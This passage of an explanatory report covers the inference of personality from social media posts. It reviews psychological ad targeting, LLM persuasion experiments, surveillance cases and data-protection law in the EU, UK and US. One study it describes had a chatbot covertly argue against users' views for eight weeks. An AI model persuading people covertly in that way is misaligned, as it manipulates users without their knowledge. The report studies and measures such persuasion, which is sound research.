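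The other two experiments found smaller relative gains. Matching raised the odds that people would install a crossword app by 31%, though mainly among people low in openness. For a puzzle game with an introverted audience, a soothing advert had an install rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for the game's usual excitable advert.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design does not rule out other differences between the groups. Advertising platforms can create such differences because, as *The A-B Test Deception* explains, their algorithms deliver each advert to its own optimised mix of users. If Facebook showed the party-themed advert mostly to students because they tend to click on it, and extraverted students bought a lot of make-up, the advert would sell well to extraverts partly because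 they were students. In the crossword experiment, one combination of advert and audience reached 8,926 people and another reached 29,277, which may reflect such sorting or how the team spent its budget.

In a later paper, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined 41 studies and found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. Messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. After they adjusted for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from inferring personality to influencing behaviour, was close to zero.

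Any effect of matching adverts to personality shrinks when the personality predictions are weak. Suppose an advert sells 10% better to people who are one standard deviation more extraverted than average. If an advertiser's predictions correlate with true scores at 0.22, people predicted to be one standard deviation above average will actually average only 0.22 standard deviations above it, so the advert will sell about 2% better to them. That could still be profitable because targeting costs almost nothing, but it does not amount to controlling anyone.

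### Arguments written for one person

An LLM can write a different argument for each person and answer their replies, so it might use a profile more effectively than an advertiser choosing between two slogans. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

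When GPT-4 had personal data about its debate opponents, the odds that they would agree more with its side afterward were 82% higher than when they debated a human. Without the data, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could have been chance. Humans given the same data were no more persuasive than humans without it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the published version, reports nearly the same main result and adds that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

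A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal data made LLMs only slightly more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Ordinary persuasive conversations moved opinions by about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

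| Experiment | Personal data | What researchers measured | What the data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty adverts, Matz and colleagues | Likes for selected pages | Purchases | 5 more per 100,000 women |
| GPT-4 debates, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* | Six answers from a survey | Agreement from 1 to 5 | About 50% higher odds of agreeing more than with GPT-4 alone |
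| Political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated opinion and reasons, in some tests also nine demographic and political facts | Opinion on a 100-point scale | 0.43 points |

The size of the experiments explains part of the disagreement. The debate study had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, and it estimated an 82% increase, with a range of 26% to 161%. The direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a modest estimate would not have been significant.

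The version without personal data was also unusually limited, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for evidence. Hackenburg's LLMs had up to ten turns and did best when told to provide facts and evidence. That instruction added 2.3 points, five times as much as personal data. If a well-informed general argument already persuades most of the people it could, knowing somebody's age will not help much. The instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate, so campaigns that want to mislead voters with an LLM have little need to profile them.

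Persuasion studies also measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven suitable studies, with outcomes ranging from changed attitudes to policy support and how effective people thought a message was. Personality matching often does well when people rate the adverts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that extraverts rated an iPhone advert aimed at extraverts as more effective, and that the amount people would pay for the phone rose by $33 with each extra standard deviation of extraversion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also uses ratings of how persuasive people found each advert, and cites a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. People may therefore rate an advert as persuasive without changing their opinion.

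Even people's ratings of messages don't always improve when the messages are personalized. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), an LLM adapted messages encouraging exercise to people's Big Five scores. People rated the individual messages no better than ones written without the scores, although their overall impression varied with how many adapted messages they had seen. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which an LLM's emotional language or expressed personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations to charity.

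These experiments mostly used self-reported traits. Someone profiling a stranger can only guess at these traits, so the benefit should be smaller still. The Zurich team did use traits inferred from Reddit histories, but the university said the results would not be published.

A persuader also has to get the person to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those voters' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

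The hidden campaign failed largely because basic income rarely came up. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of that group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, since both chatbots knew which side to argue against. But it suggests that finding an occasion to persuade someone is a bigger obstacle than finding the right words, and a personality score doesn't help to find that occasion.

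Persuasion can do harm even when its effects are small. A hypothetical campaign that changed one vote in a thousand would change 10,000 votes among ten million voters, enough to decide a close election. Warnings may not help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that adverts matched to people's openness kept their advantage when people knew about the targeting. The evidence is weakest for the common fear that someone can use a hidden profile to steer a particular person.

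### Governments

A government can refuse a visa, send an officer or make an arrest without having to persuade the person it has profiled, so even a crude guess about that person can do serious damage.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, describes a case that OpenAI reported in February 2025. OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China, whose operators had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and send information about them to the Chinese authorities. The operators also wrote sales material describing how reports could reach embassies and intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad, and had ChatGPT analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights.

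OpenAI's report is good evidence that people were building such a tool and hoped to sell it. But the operators used ChatGPT for programming and paperwork, and the case doesn't show whether the finished tool identified anyone correctly or harmed any protester. AI companies also see only what happens on their own services, so a report like this would miss a government that runs a free model on its own computers.

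Hussain also summarises reports about systems already in use. Russia's Oculus project uses automated text detection to filter online content and monitor people who share restricted material. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that supposedly signals social instability. It is the clearest example here of a state intervening in people's lives because of uncertain, probabilistic results, which the authorities have sometimes done, although the platform draws on much more than public posts.

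Democracies also screen posts. Since 2019, the United States has asked nearly all visa applicants to list their social media accounts, and in June 2025 the State Department told student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public. Governments have a legitimate interest in reading public threats of violence, and an officer who finds one has not invaded anyone's privacy. Problems arise when software looks for attitudes. An officer may read a joke, a quotation or a bitter remark about a war as evidence of hostility, and the applicant may get no chance to explain. Applicants also can't refuse the check without giving up the visa. Outsiders can't judge how often such screening goes wrong unless the government publishes its errors.

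### Employers, insurers and people with a grudge

There is little good evidence about employers' and insurers' use of these profiles. A rejected applicant can't tell whether a program scored her as neurotic, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that such cases don't occur. It doesn't show that they are common either.

In 2009, a Canadian woman on sick leave for depression said that her insurer, Manulife, had stopped her payments after seeing Facebook photographs of her enjoying herself at a party and on holiday. Manulife said that it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on Facebook. Such photographs are poor evidence that someone has recovered, because people with depression do go to parties, some on their doctor's advice.

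The evidence on stalkers and harassers is mostly about what they could do. LLM agents can cheaply trace some accounts and write dossiers with damaging errors, but the dossiers described earlier were given only to the volunteers they were about. Nobody has a reliable count of people whom a stranger has profiled with an LLM and then harassed, and victims often wouldn't know how their harasser found them.

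In a documented case of outing from 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available phone location data, rather than posts, to link a senior American priest to the gay dating app Grindr, and he resigned. A prediction from Facebook Likes would have been much easier for him to deny, but an accusation can do harm without proof. In a country that punishes homosexuality, or in a family that would throw out a gay son, a rumour backed by a computer's score may be enough to put someone in danger, even if the label is wrong.

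Another possible harm, which Hussain describes, is that people will censor themselves if they think someone is monitoring them. There is some evidence of this in reading habits. Visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013. But those readers were reacting to government surveillance that had received huge publicity. It is much less clear whether quiet inference by researchers or advertisers has a similar effect, since most people don't know about it. If mossyledger found her row in PANDORA, she might stop writing about her bad winters. Other people having bad winters would then have fewer comments to read, and no dataset would record the ones she didn't write.

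### Benefits

Persuasion can help people, and some of the best results don't require a profile. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that LLMs write better donation appeals than people do, at different levels of personalisation. Matz and colleagues point to research in which health messages adapted to people's psychology changed the behaviour of patients and groups at risk, and suggest offering support to highly neurotic people with early signs of depression. Such offers need to be based on an accurate assessment of the person, or at least be worded tactfully.

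Posts can contain early signs of illness. In a 2018 study in Philadelphia, nearly 700 hospital patients let researchers compare their Facebook posts with their medical records. Given one patient diagnosed with depression and one without, a model using only posts from before the diagnosis identified the patient with depression 69% of the time. That is too inaccurate to diagnose anyone, but it could help a doctor decide which patients to ask about depression. The patients had agreed to take part, and patients expect doctors to ask about their mood.

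Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted its users to distressed tweets, was withdrawn too soon to establish whether it saved or endangered anybody. The case for it was strong. A friend who missed a desperate tweet at 3 a.m. might see the alert in the morning and call. Most alerts would probably have been false, because genuine crises are rare among tweets, but an unnecessary call does little harm, and a caring friend could tolerate many false alarms to save one life. However, bullies could also have signed up.

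Samaritans could have kept much of the benefit by asking people for consent before monitoring their tweets. Someone who knows she has bad nights could choose friends to receive alerts about her tweets. This would miss people who never sign up, who may include those in the most danger. But it would prevent bullies from receiving the alerts, and a person who had chosen her friends would be less likely to stop tweeting for fear of being watched.

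Testing software for bias is the best-supported benefit of labelled accounts. The PANDORA team needed to know users' genders to show that its gender classifier made more mistakes about women. A company that sorts customers with such a classifier might never notice the problem, and the women it misjudged would have no way to discover it. The published result is a few percentages and exposes nobody. A team can run the same test on volunteers, or keep the labelled accounts on its own computers and publish only the error rates.

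## What data protection and privacy law allows

Suppose a university's researchers download the comments of 10,000 pseudonymous Reddit accounts and have an LLM label each account with Big Five scores, an age and a home city. To help others test software for bias, they plan to publish the usernames, labels and comments in a file that anyone can download. They have not asked any of the users for permission.

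The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers nearly everything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, analysing and publishing them. It applies to organisations in the EU wherever the users live, and to organisations elsewhere if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. An organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, but consent is only one of six. A public university can often rely on its public task of doing research, so the lack of consent doesn't by itself make a project unlawful.

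### Is a username personal data?

Data are personal if they relate to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on both conditions in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random code in place of each name. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

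The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. Most Reddit comments are opinions, so under this ruling they would relate to the people who wrote them.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that coded data are always personal data for everyone. Coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't undo the coding and can't identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking. When deciding whether people can be identified, the Court also disregards methods that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

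The university can't know in advance which of its 10,000 users someone could trace, though it could argue that slowkettle, who reveals little, is not identifiable in this sense. Tracing some accounts costs only a few dollars. The legal test depends partly on cost and available technology, so cheaper tracing brings more accounts under the GDPR without any change in the law.

Replacing the usernames with numbers would not help much. According to *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025), the SRB had filtered and generalised the comments to eliminate duplicates, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether one person or several had made a particular comment. The university's file would instead keep all of mossyledger's comments together in their exact wording. Publishing the file also makes it more likely to count as personal data, because the Court treats coded data as personal if its recipients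 may be able to identify someone, and anyone could receive a public file, including an investigator or a former partner. Stalla-Bourdillon recommends the "motivated intruder" test, which the ICO, the UK's regulator, uses to check whether a determined person could identify someone in the data.

Another case shows that a few details can be enough to identify a person. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, accused an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud in a press release that gave her age, gender, nationality, grant amount and the fact that her father worked at the university. A journalist worked out who she was. A lower court dismissed her claim, partly because an investigative journalist is not an average reader, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision in 2024 (European Law Blog, 2024). According to Wahl (2025), in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press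 Release*, she received €50,000 in 2025, and Greek courts found her innocent of all the charges. The university's file would contain the same kinds of details about 10,000 people.

### Is an inferred trait sensitive?

The GDPR bans the use of special category data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Age, home city and personality are not special categories. But a neuroticism score partly measures proneness to anxiety and depression, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as health data, though the law on this is unsettled.

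European judges interpret the list broadly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Out-Law reports that in 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held that such a declaration was special category data because it could indirectly disclose the person's sexual orientation. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, quotes the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

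The Court went further in 2023, in case C-252/21, when it said that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the organisation was looking for it. In 2024 it also held that an online order for pharmacy medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else. Using a classifier to label a user as depressed would therefore be processing special category data about her, even if the label is wrong.

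The Court also said in 2023 that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole collection. Suppose one comment in 1,000 reveals something about the writer's health, religion, politics or sexuality. A user with 1,700 comments, the average in PANDORA, would have an 82% chance of having written at least one such comment. On that assumption, the university's file would contain sensitive data about roughly 8,200 of its 10,000 users, even if the researchers only wanted to know who was extraverted.

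The broad interpretation protects people whose secrets someone could infer, as Rumbold and Wilson wanted for the actress with the genetic disorder. But it also covers nearly any long text, because a skilled enough reader can infer something sensitive from it. If the strictest rules apply to everything, organisations may stop taking them seriously, or regulators may enforce them only against the organisations they happen to notice.

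### What have users "manifestly made public"?

One exception lets organisations use sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court has interpreted it narrowly, so it may not cover a project based on public posts.

In the 2023 case, Meta, Facebook's owner, had combined its users' data with records of what they did on other websites. The Court held that visiting a dating site or a political party's page does not make a person's interest in it public. Clicking a Like button or posting something makes that interest public only if the person has deliberately chosen, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

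Someone who shows her diagnosis in a flair on a public subreddit probably meets this test, but someone whose account is public only because she never changed the default setting may not.

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In case C-446/21, decided in 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this did not entitle Meta to collect other data about his sexuality from outside websites and apps and use them for advertising.

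A trait that a user has never stated is even further from being "manifestly made public". If slowkettle is pregnant and has told nobody, the university can't rely on this exception to infer her pregnancy from her comment about the bedroom. The exception also doesn't cover what mossyledger discloses about her sister's illness, because it applies only to what people disclose about themselves. The university might therefore be able to copy a diagnosis from a user's flair but not infer one.

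### What researchers must do

The GDPR treats research more leniently than most other purposes. Researchers may reuse data collected for another reason, keep them longer and refuse a deletion request that would seriously impair the study. In return, they must collect only the data they need and work without identifying people where they can.

Researchers who don't have explicit consent to use sensitive data can rely on a research exception, but only if EU or national law provides for it. Germany's law allows such research if the university's interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. It allows publication of the personal data only if those people consent or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. A German university could probably carry out the study, but it could not publish the file.

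The university must also tell users, normally within a month, what data it holds about them, why, and who will receive the data. Researchers can skip this if it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the study, but they must then protect users in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A program that sent one message every ten seconds would reach 10,000 accounts in about 28 hours, so disproportionate effort is a weak excuse here unless Reddit blocks the messages.

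Replacing the usernames after collecting the posts would not remove the duty to inform the people who wrote them. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice judged that duty from the position of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) when it collected the comments, so it did not matter whether Deloitte, which later received them in pseudonymised form, could identify anyone.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. A data broker might have used that wording to argue that its file of Reddit usernames was not personal data, because the broker could not find the users' names.

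The member states rejected the new definition in the position they agreed in October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition and added a provision on standards for pseudonymisation. They also added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. The privacy group noyb complained that their text creates "massive loopholes for AI".

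The proposal would also define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time. Under the Commission's wording, research includes work that supports innovation and may also serve a commercial interest. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament leading on the proposal have since put forward opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows an international template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence about commercial interest.

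The university's study would probably count as research under either definition, but a company that builds a personality model to sell adverts would benefit much more from Salla's. A marketing firm could claim to be contributing to knowledge, as Cambridge Analytica might have done. The Commission's wording also requires research to follow the ethical standards of its field, so a team that ignored its ethics committee, as the Zurich team did, could lose the legal advantages of research. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, argues that the definition should depend on researchers' methods rather than on whether their work is likely to lead to innovation.

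None of this is law yet, so the university has to follow the existing rules. The member states can't begin final negotiations until the Parliament has agreed its position. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in the Parliament had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

### What the AI Act forbids

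The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, including "social scoring". It forbids using AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated setting. A city housing office would probably break this rule if it refused an applicant a flat because software had judged her neurotic from her Reddit comments.

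The Act also forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality. It bans using biometric data, such as faces and voices, to infer people's race, politics or sexual orientation. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools also covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to software that infers employees' emotions from their posts.

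The Act otherwise allows inferring personality from text, so an advertiser may do it, although the GDPR still applies. Employers may use AI to assess applicants, but the Act classes this as high-risk, so developers will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act does not cover the university's model if its only purpose is research. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes amendments, approved by the Parliament in June 2026, that simplify compliance but keep the main provisions.

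### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but amended its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", public or private, commercial or not. This definition is about as broad as the Commission's proposal. The Act also lets people consent to an area of research, such as language and mental health, when the researchers can't yet say exactly what they will study.

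Researchers can rely on the research provisions only if their work is unlikely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. Except in approved medical research, they also may not use the data to make decisions about particular people. A British university could therefore study mossyledger's comments but not use her scores to decide whether to admit her.

British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people from de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The law provides defences, including one for people who test whether the de-identification works. The offence gives a university some reason to share a coded file with a British partner, but it does little to protect people in a public file, because a reader in another country faces little risk of prosecution.

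### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly cover businesses. An American university would follow the Common Rule, which often exempts studies of public posts.

California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public. But its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes or intelligence. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that such inferences are personal information even if the business drew them from public sources.

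Suppose mossyledger lives in California and a data broker scrapes her comments. On the attorney general's reading, the law protects the broker's entry "neuroticism: high" but not her comment about a bad winter. She can ask to see the entry and tell the broker not to sell it. Mainz's critics draw a similar distinction between reading a post and using it to infer something else. But the attorney general's opinion isn't binding on courts, and the law covers only businesses that are fairly large or trade heavily in data, so a nonprofit university could publish her score without breaking it.

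Colorado's privacy rules also treat some inferences as sensitive, including those about health, religion and sexual orientation. A business usually needs consent to make them, unless it deletes them within 24 hours and meets other conditions. Most state privacy laws exempt public information, so a resident's protection depends on whether a court or regulator would extend that exemption to inferences drawn from it.

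Government agencies face a different limit, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. According to the "mosaic theory", collecting many facts can be a search even if collecting each one would not be. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court based its decision on the fact that they had attached a device to the car, but five justices suggested that long-term tracking could itself violate a person's expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's location. The prosecutors had obtained 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day.

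The mosaic theory seems to fit an LLM that assembles a dossier from hundreds of harmless comments, but American courts have generally found that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they post publicly. People choose to write comments, whereas a phone reports its location without its owner doing anything. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objects that the theory gives the police no clear way to know when they have collected too much, such as whether reading becomes a search at the 50th comment or the 5,000th. For now, American police can probably profile mossyledger from her public comments without a warrant.

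The best-known American scraping case involved hiQ Labs, which collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their workers were likely to leave. LinkedIn tried to stop it, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public pages probably does not break the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping.

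In 2024 another federal court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data collection company, from scraping public pages while logged out. Someone who logs in to collect posts is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who does not. These cases are mostly about a platform's control of its website. The workers whose departures hiQ predicted were not parties to the dispute, although some might have lost a promotion because of the predictions.

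### Penalties for scraped profiles

A Belgian case resembles the university's project. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, analysed tweets about a French political scandal in 2018. It collected data on more than 55,000 accounts and classified more than 3,300 of them by political leaning. After critics questioned its methods, it published its raw data, which included details of some users' religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Belgian regulator fined the organisation €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200. The regulator ruled that public tweets still have legal protection and that the researchers should have pseudonymised the files before publishing them.

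The company Bisnode compiled records of millions of business owners from public registers but notified only those whose email addresses it had, arguing that letters to the rest would cost too much. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined it about €220,000 for not notifying the others. A court upheld much of the decision but sent part of it back. In 2024 the French regulator fined KASPR €240,000 for scraping contact details from LinkedIn, including those of users who had restricted who could see them.

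Clearview AI, an American company, has received the largest fines. It collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and turned each face into a numerical code. Police officers can upload a picture of a stranger and see matching photographs with links to their sources. Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that European law did not apply to it. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

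European regulators have had trouble collecting their fines from Clearview, which has no office in the EU and, according to noyb, has ignored them. The UK's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company's customers were foreign police forces. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

American law had more practical effect in some ways. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data and lets people sue those that don't. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, but it could still serve the police outside Illinois.

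The Clearview decisions are weaker precedent for personality scores than for faces. A code that identifies a face is clearly special category data under the GDPR, and the AI Act now bans untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases. No comparable rule explicitly covers text. But regulators rejected Clearview's main defence on the grounds that putting something online doesn't mean agreeing to every later use, and that reasoning applies equally to Reddit comments.

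### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions others draw from that data. In 2014, for instance, the Court of Justice ruled that applicants for residence permits had no right to see an official's legal analysis of their applications, because the analysis was not itself personal data.

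Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and influence important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

- why it is acceptable to draw this inference from these data
- why the inference is relevant to the decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

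People could also challenge an inference afterwards. Suppose an employer rejects mossyledger for an accounting job because a program rated her as neurotic based on her comments about a bad winter. The employer would have to justify using those comments in hiring and explain how neuroticism is relevant to accounting. It would also have to defend the score's accuracy, which would be difficult because such scores correlate with questionnaire results at about 0.3.

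The GDPR requires accuracy and fairness, and court rulings have strengthened it since 2019. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people may demand a real explanation of how such a decision was made. But these rulings help only when a score largely determines a decision, so they may not cover a recruiter who glances at a personality score and then reads the CV.

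A right to be protected from unacceptable inferences would require someone to decide which inferences are acceptable, and people disagree about that. For example, some think it is reasonable for an insurer to infer from photographs that someone smokes, while others consider it spying. Companies would say that explaining their methods exposes trade secrets. In the United States, the right could also conflict with freedom of speech, since the Supreme Court suggested in a 2011 case about drug marketing that creating and sharing information is speech.

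A more basic weakness is that a reasonable inference can still expose a secret. If a program correctly infers that a man is gay, the right lets him question whether the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, but a requirement of accuracy doesn't help him. That requirement might encourage companies to collect more data to show that their guesses are sound. The right is therefore best suited to regulating employers, insurers and lenders, who can be asked to defend their decisions, and would do little about a stalker.

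### Where law and ethics part

The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, and the stalker who pastes slowkettle's comments into a chatbot at home can claim that exemption. The Court of Justice has ruled that the exemption does not cover a home security camera that also films the street, or a personal website that names other people. It might not cover systematic profiling of a stranger either, but slowkettle is unlikely to discover the profiling and complain. Other laws, such as those against harassment, usually apply only once the stalker uses the result.

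The law also has a gap for AI models. European regulators said in 2024 that a trained model can be anonymous if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. The university might therefore be able to publish its personality model even though it could not publish its file. The model could be more dangerous than the file, because a stranger could use it to score millions of people who were never in the study. Anyone who uses it on others must comply with the GDPR, but the university would have little responsibility for what they do.

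| Practice | Probable legal position | Main ethical question |
|---|---|---|
| An American nonprofit publishes inferred personality scores | Often lawful | Users never agreed and can be traced |
| A stranger profiles one user at home | Often outside the GDPR | The user may be in danger |
| An EU university publishes a model but no comments | May be lawful | Others can use it on people outside the study |
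| An EU charity scans tweets for suicidal thoughts without consent | Probably unlawful | It might save lives |
| An EU university infers users' sexual orientation to test software for bias | Unlawful without consent or a research law that permits it | The test could protect the same group |

In the last two rows, a good purpose may not be enough to make the inference lawful. A charity that ran something like Samaritans Radar in the EU today would be inferring health data about people who had not asked for help. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person can't give consent, which the charity could hardly show for everyone whose tweets it scanned. Asking people to sign up in advance would solve the legal problem but reach fewer of those in danger.

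The law leaves more room for the bias test. Researchers can ask volunteers for their sexual orientation, or rely on a national research law where one exists. The AI Act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data won't do. These routes take time and money, so a small team may give up on a test that would have exposed a real problem. But none of them requires publishing a dataset of gay Reddit users, which could hurt the people the test was meant to help.

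American law can give the people in a dataset little protection. After researchers published data from OkCupid profiles in 2016, the dating site got the data removed by claiming copyright, which protected the company's interest in its website. Users whose answers about sex and drugs were in the file had no comparably simple claim of their own.

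## Releasing the dataset: arguments, cases and forms of access

Researchers who have labelled thousands of accounts must decide whether to give the file to anyone else. They can publish their findings without it.

### Why researchers share

Sharing the data lets other people check the work. For example, they would need the interview transcripts to test whether the model that predicted conscientiousness so well was partly detecting who was a firefighter.

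Releasing a dataset also helps researchers who couldn't collect the data themselves. Gjurković calls the shortage of public datasets one of the main obstacles to studying personality through text. Reddit once let anyone fetch its data but now decides case by case, and Pushshift, a service for searching an archive of Reddit comments, was open only until 2023. Reddit's own staff still have all the data, and if only they and a few rich universities can study the site, hardly anyone can challenge their claims about it.

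Researchers also can't always collect the same kind of data again. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) wanted to compare AI-written discussions with human ones. They were more confident that PANDORA's comments came from people because the comments date from before ChatGPT. Researchers who start collecting today don't have that assurance.

Funders also often require researchers to share their data. The US National Science Foundation made sharing a condition of its grant for a Harvard study of Facebook profiles, and the resulting data release became the best-known failure in this field.

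These are all reasons to let other researchers use the data, but not to let everybody download it. The best argument for open publication is that a team controlling access can turn away its critics. An independent archive could decide who gets access instead, although it would need money and staff.

### Why they hesitate

A team can delay releasing a dataset, but it can't undo the release. *Harvard Researchers Accused of Breaching Students' Privacy* (Parry, 2011) describes a study of tweets about protests at a G20 summit in Pittsburgh. After police arrested some people for using Twitter to help demonstrators evade officers, one of the main people in the study deleted his account, not knowing that the researchers had archived his tweets. Alex Halavais, who ran the study, said that neither he nor an ethics board could have predicted that a tweet might count as a crime.

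Researchers who release a dataset also have to guess what people will be able to do with it for as long as copies exist. Tracing people from their posts has become easier, which has already made PANDORA riskier than it was when the team described it in 2020. Someone who obtains a dataset to study slang can also use it later to train a hiring tool, and the people in it will probably never hear about either project.

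### The "anonymous" university

In 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began the "Tastes, Ties, and Time" project by downloading the Facebook profiles of an entire class of 1,640 first-year students. They repeated the download every year until 2009. They recorded each student's home state, politics, friends, romantic interests and favourite films, and inferred race and ethnicity partly from photographs. The college supplied housing records. Facebook, the college and Harvard's ethics board had all agreed, but nobody told the students. Jason Kaufman, who led the project, thought telling them risked "frightening people unnecessarily".

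The team released the first year's data in September 2008 and described the source as "an anonymous, northeastern American university". It had replaced names with numbers and planned to hold back the titles of favourite books and films until 2011, because a list of tastes can identify a person. Researchers who wanted the data had to apply and promise not to identify the students, but anyone could download the codebook, which described the contents in detail.

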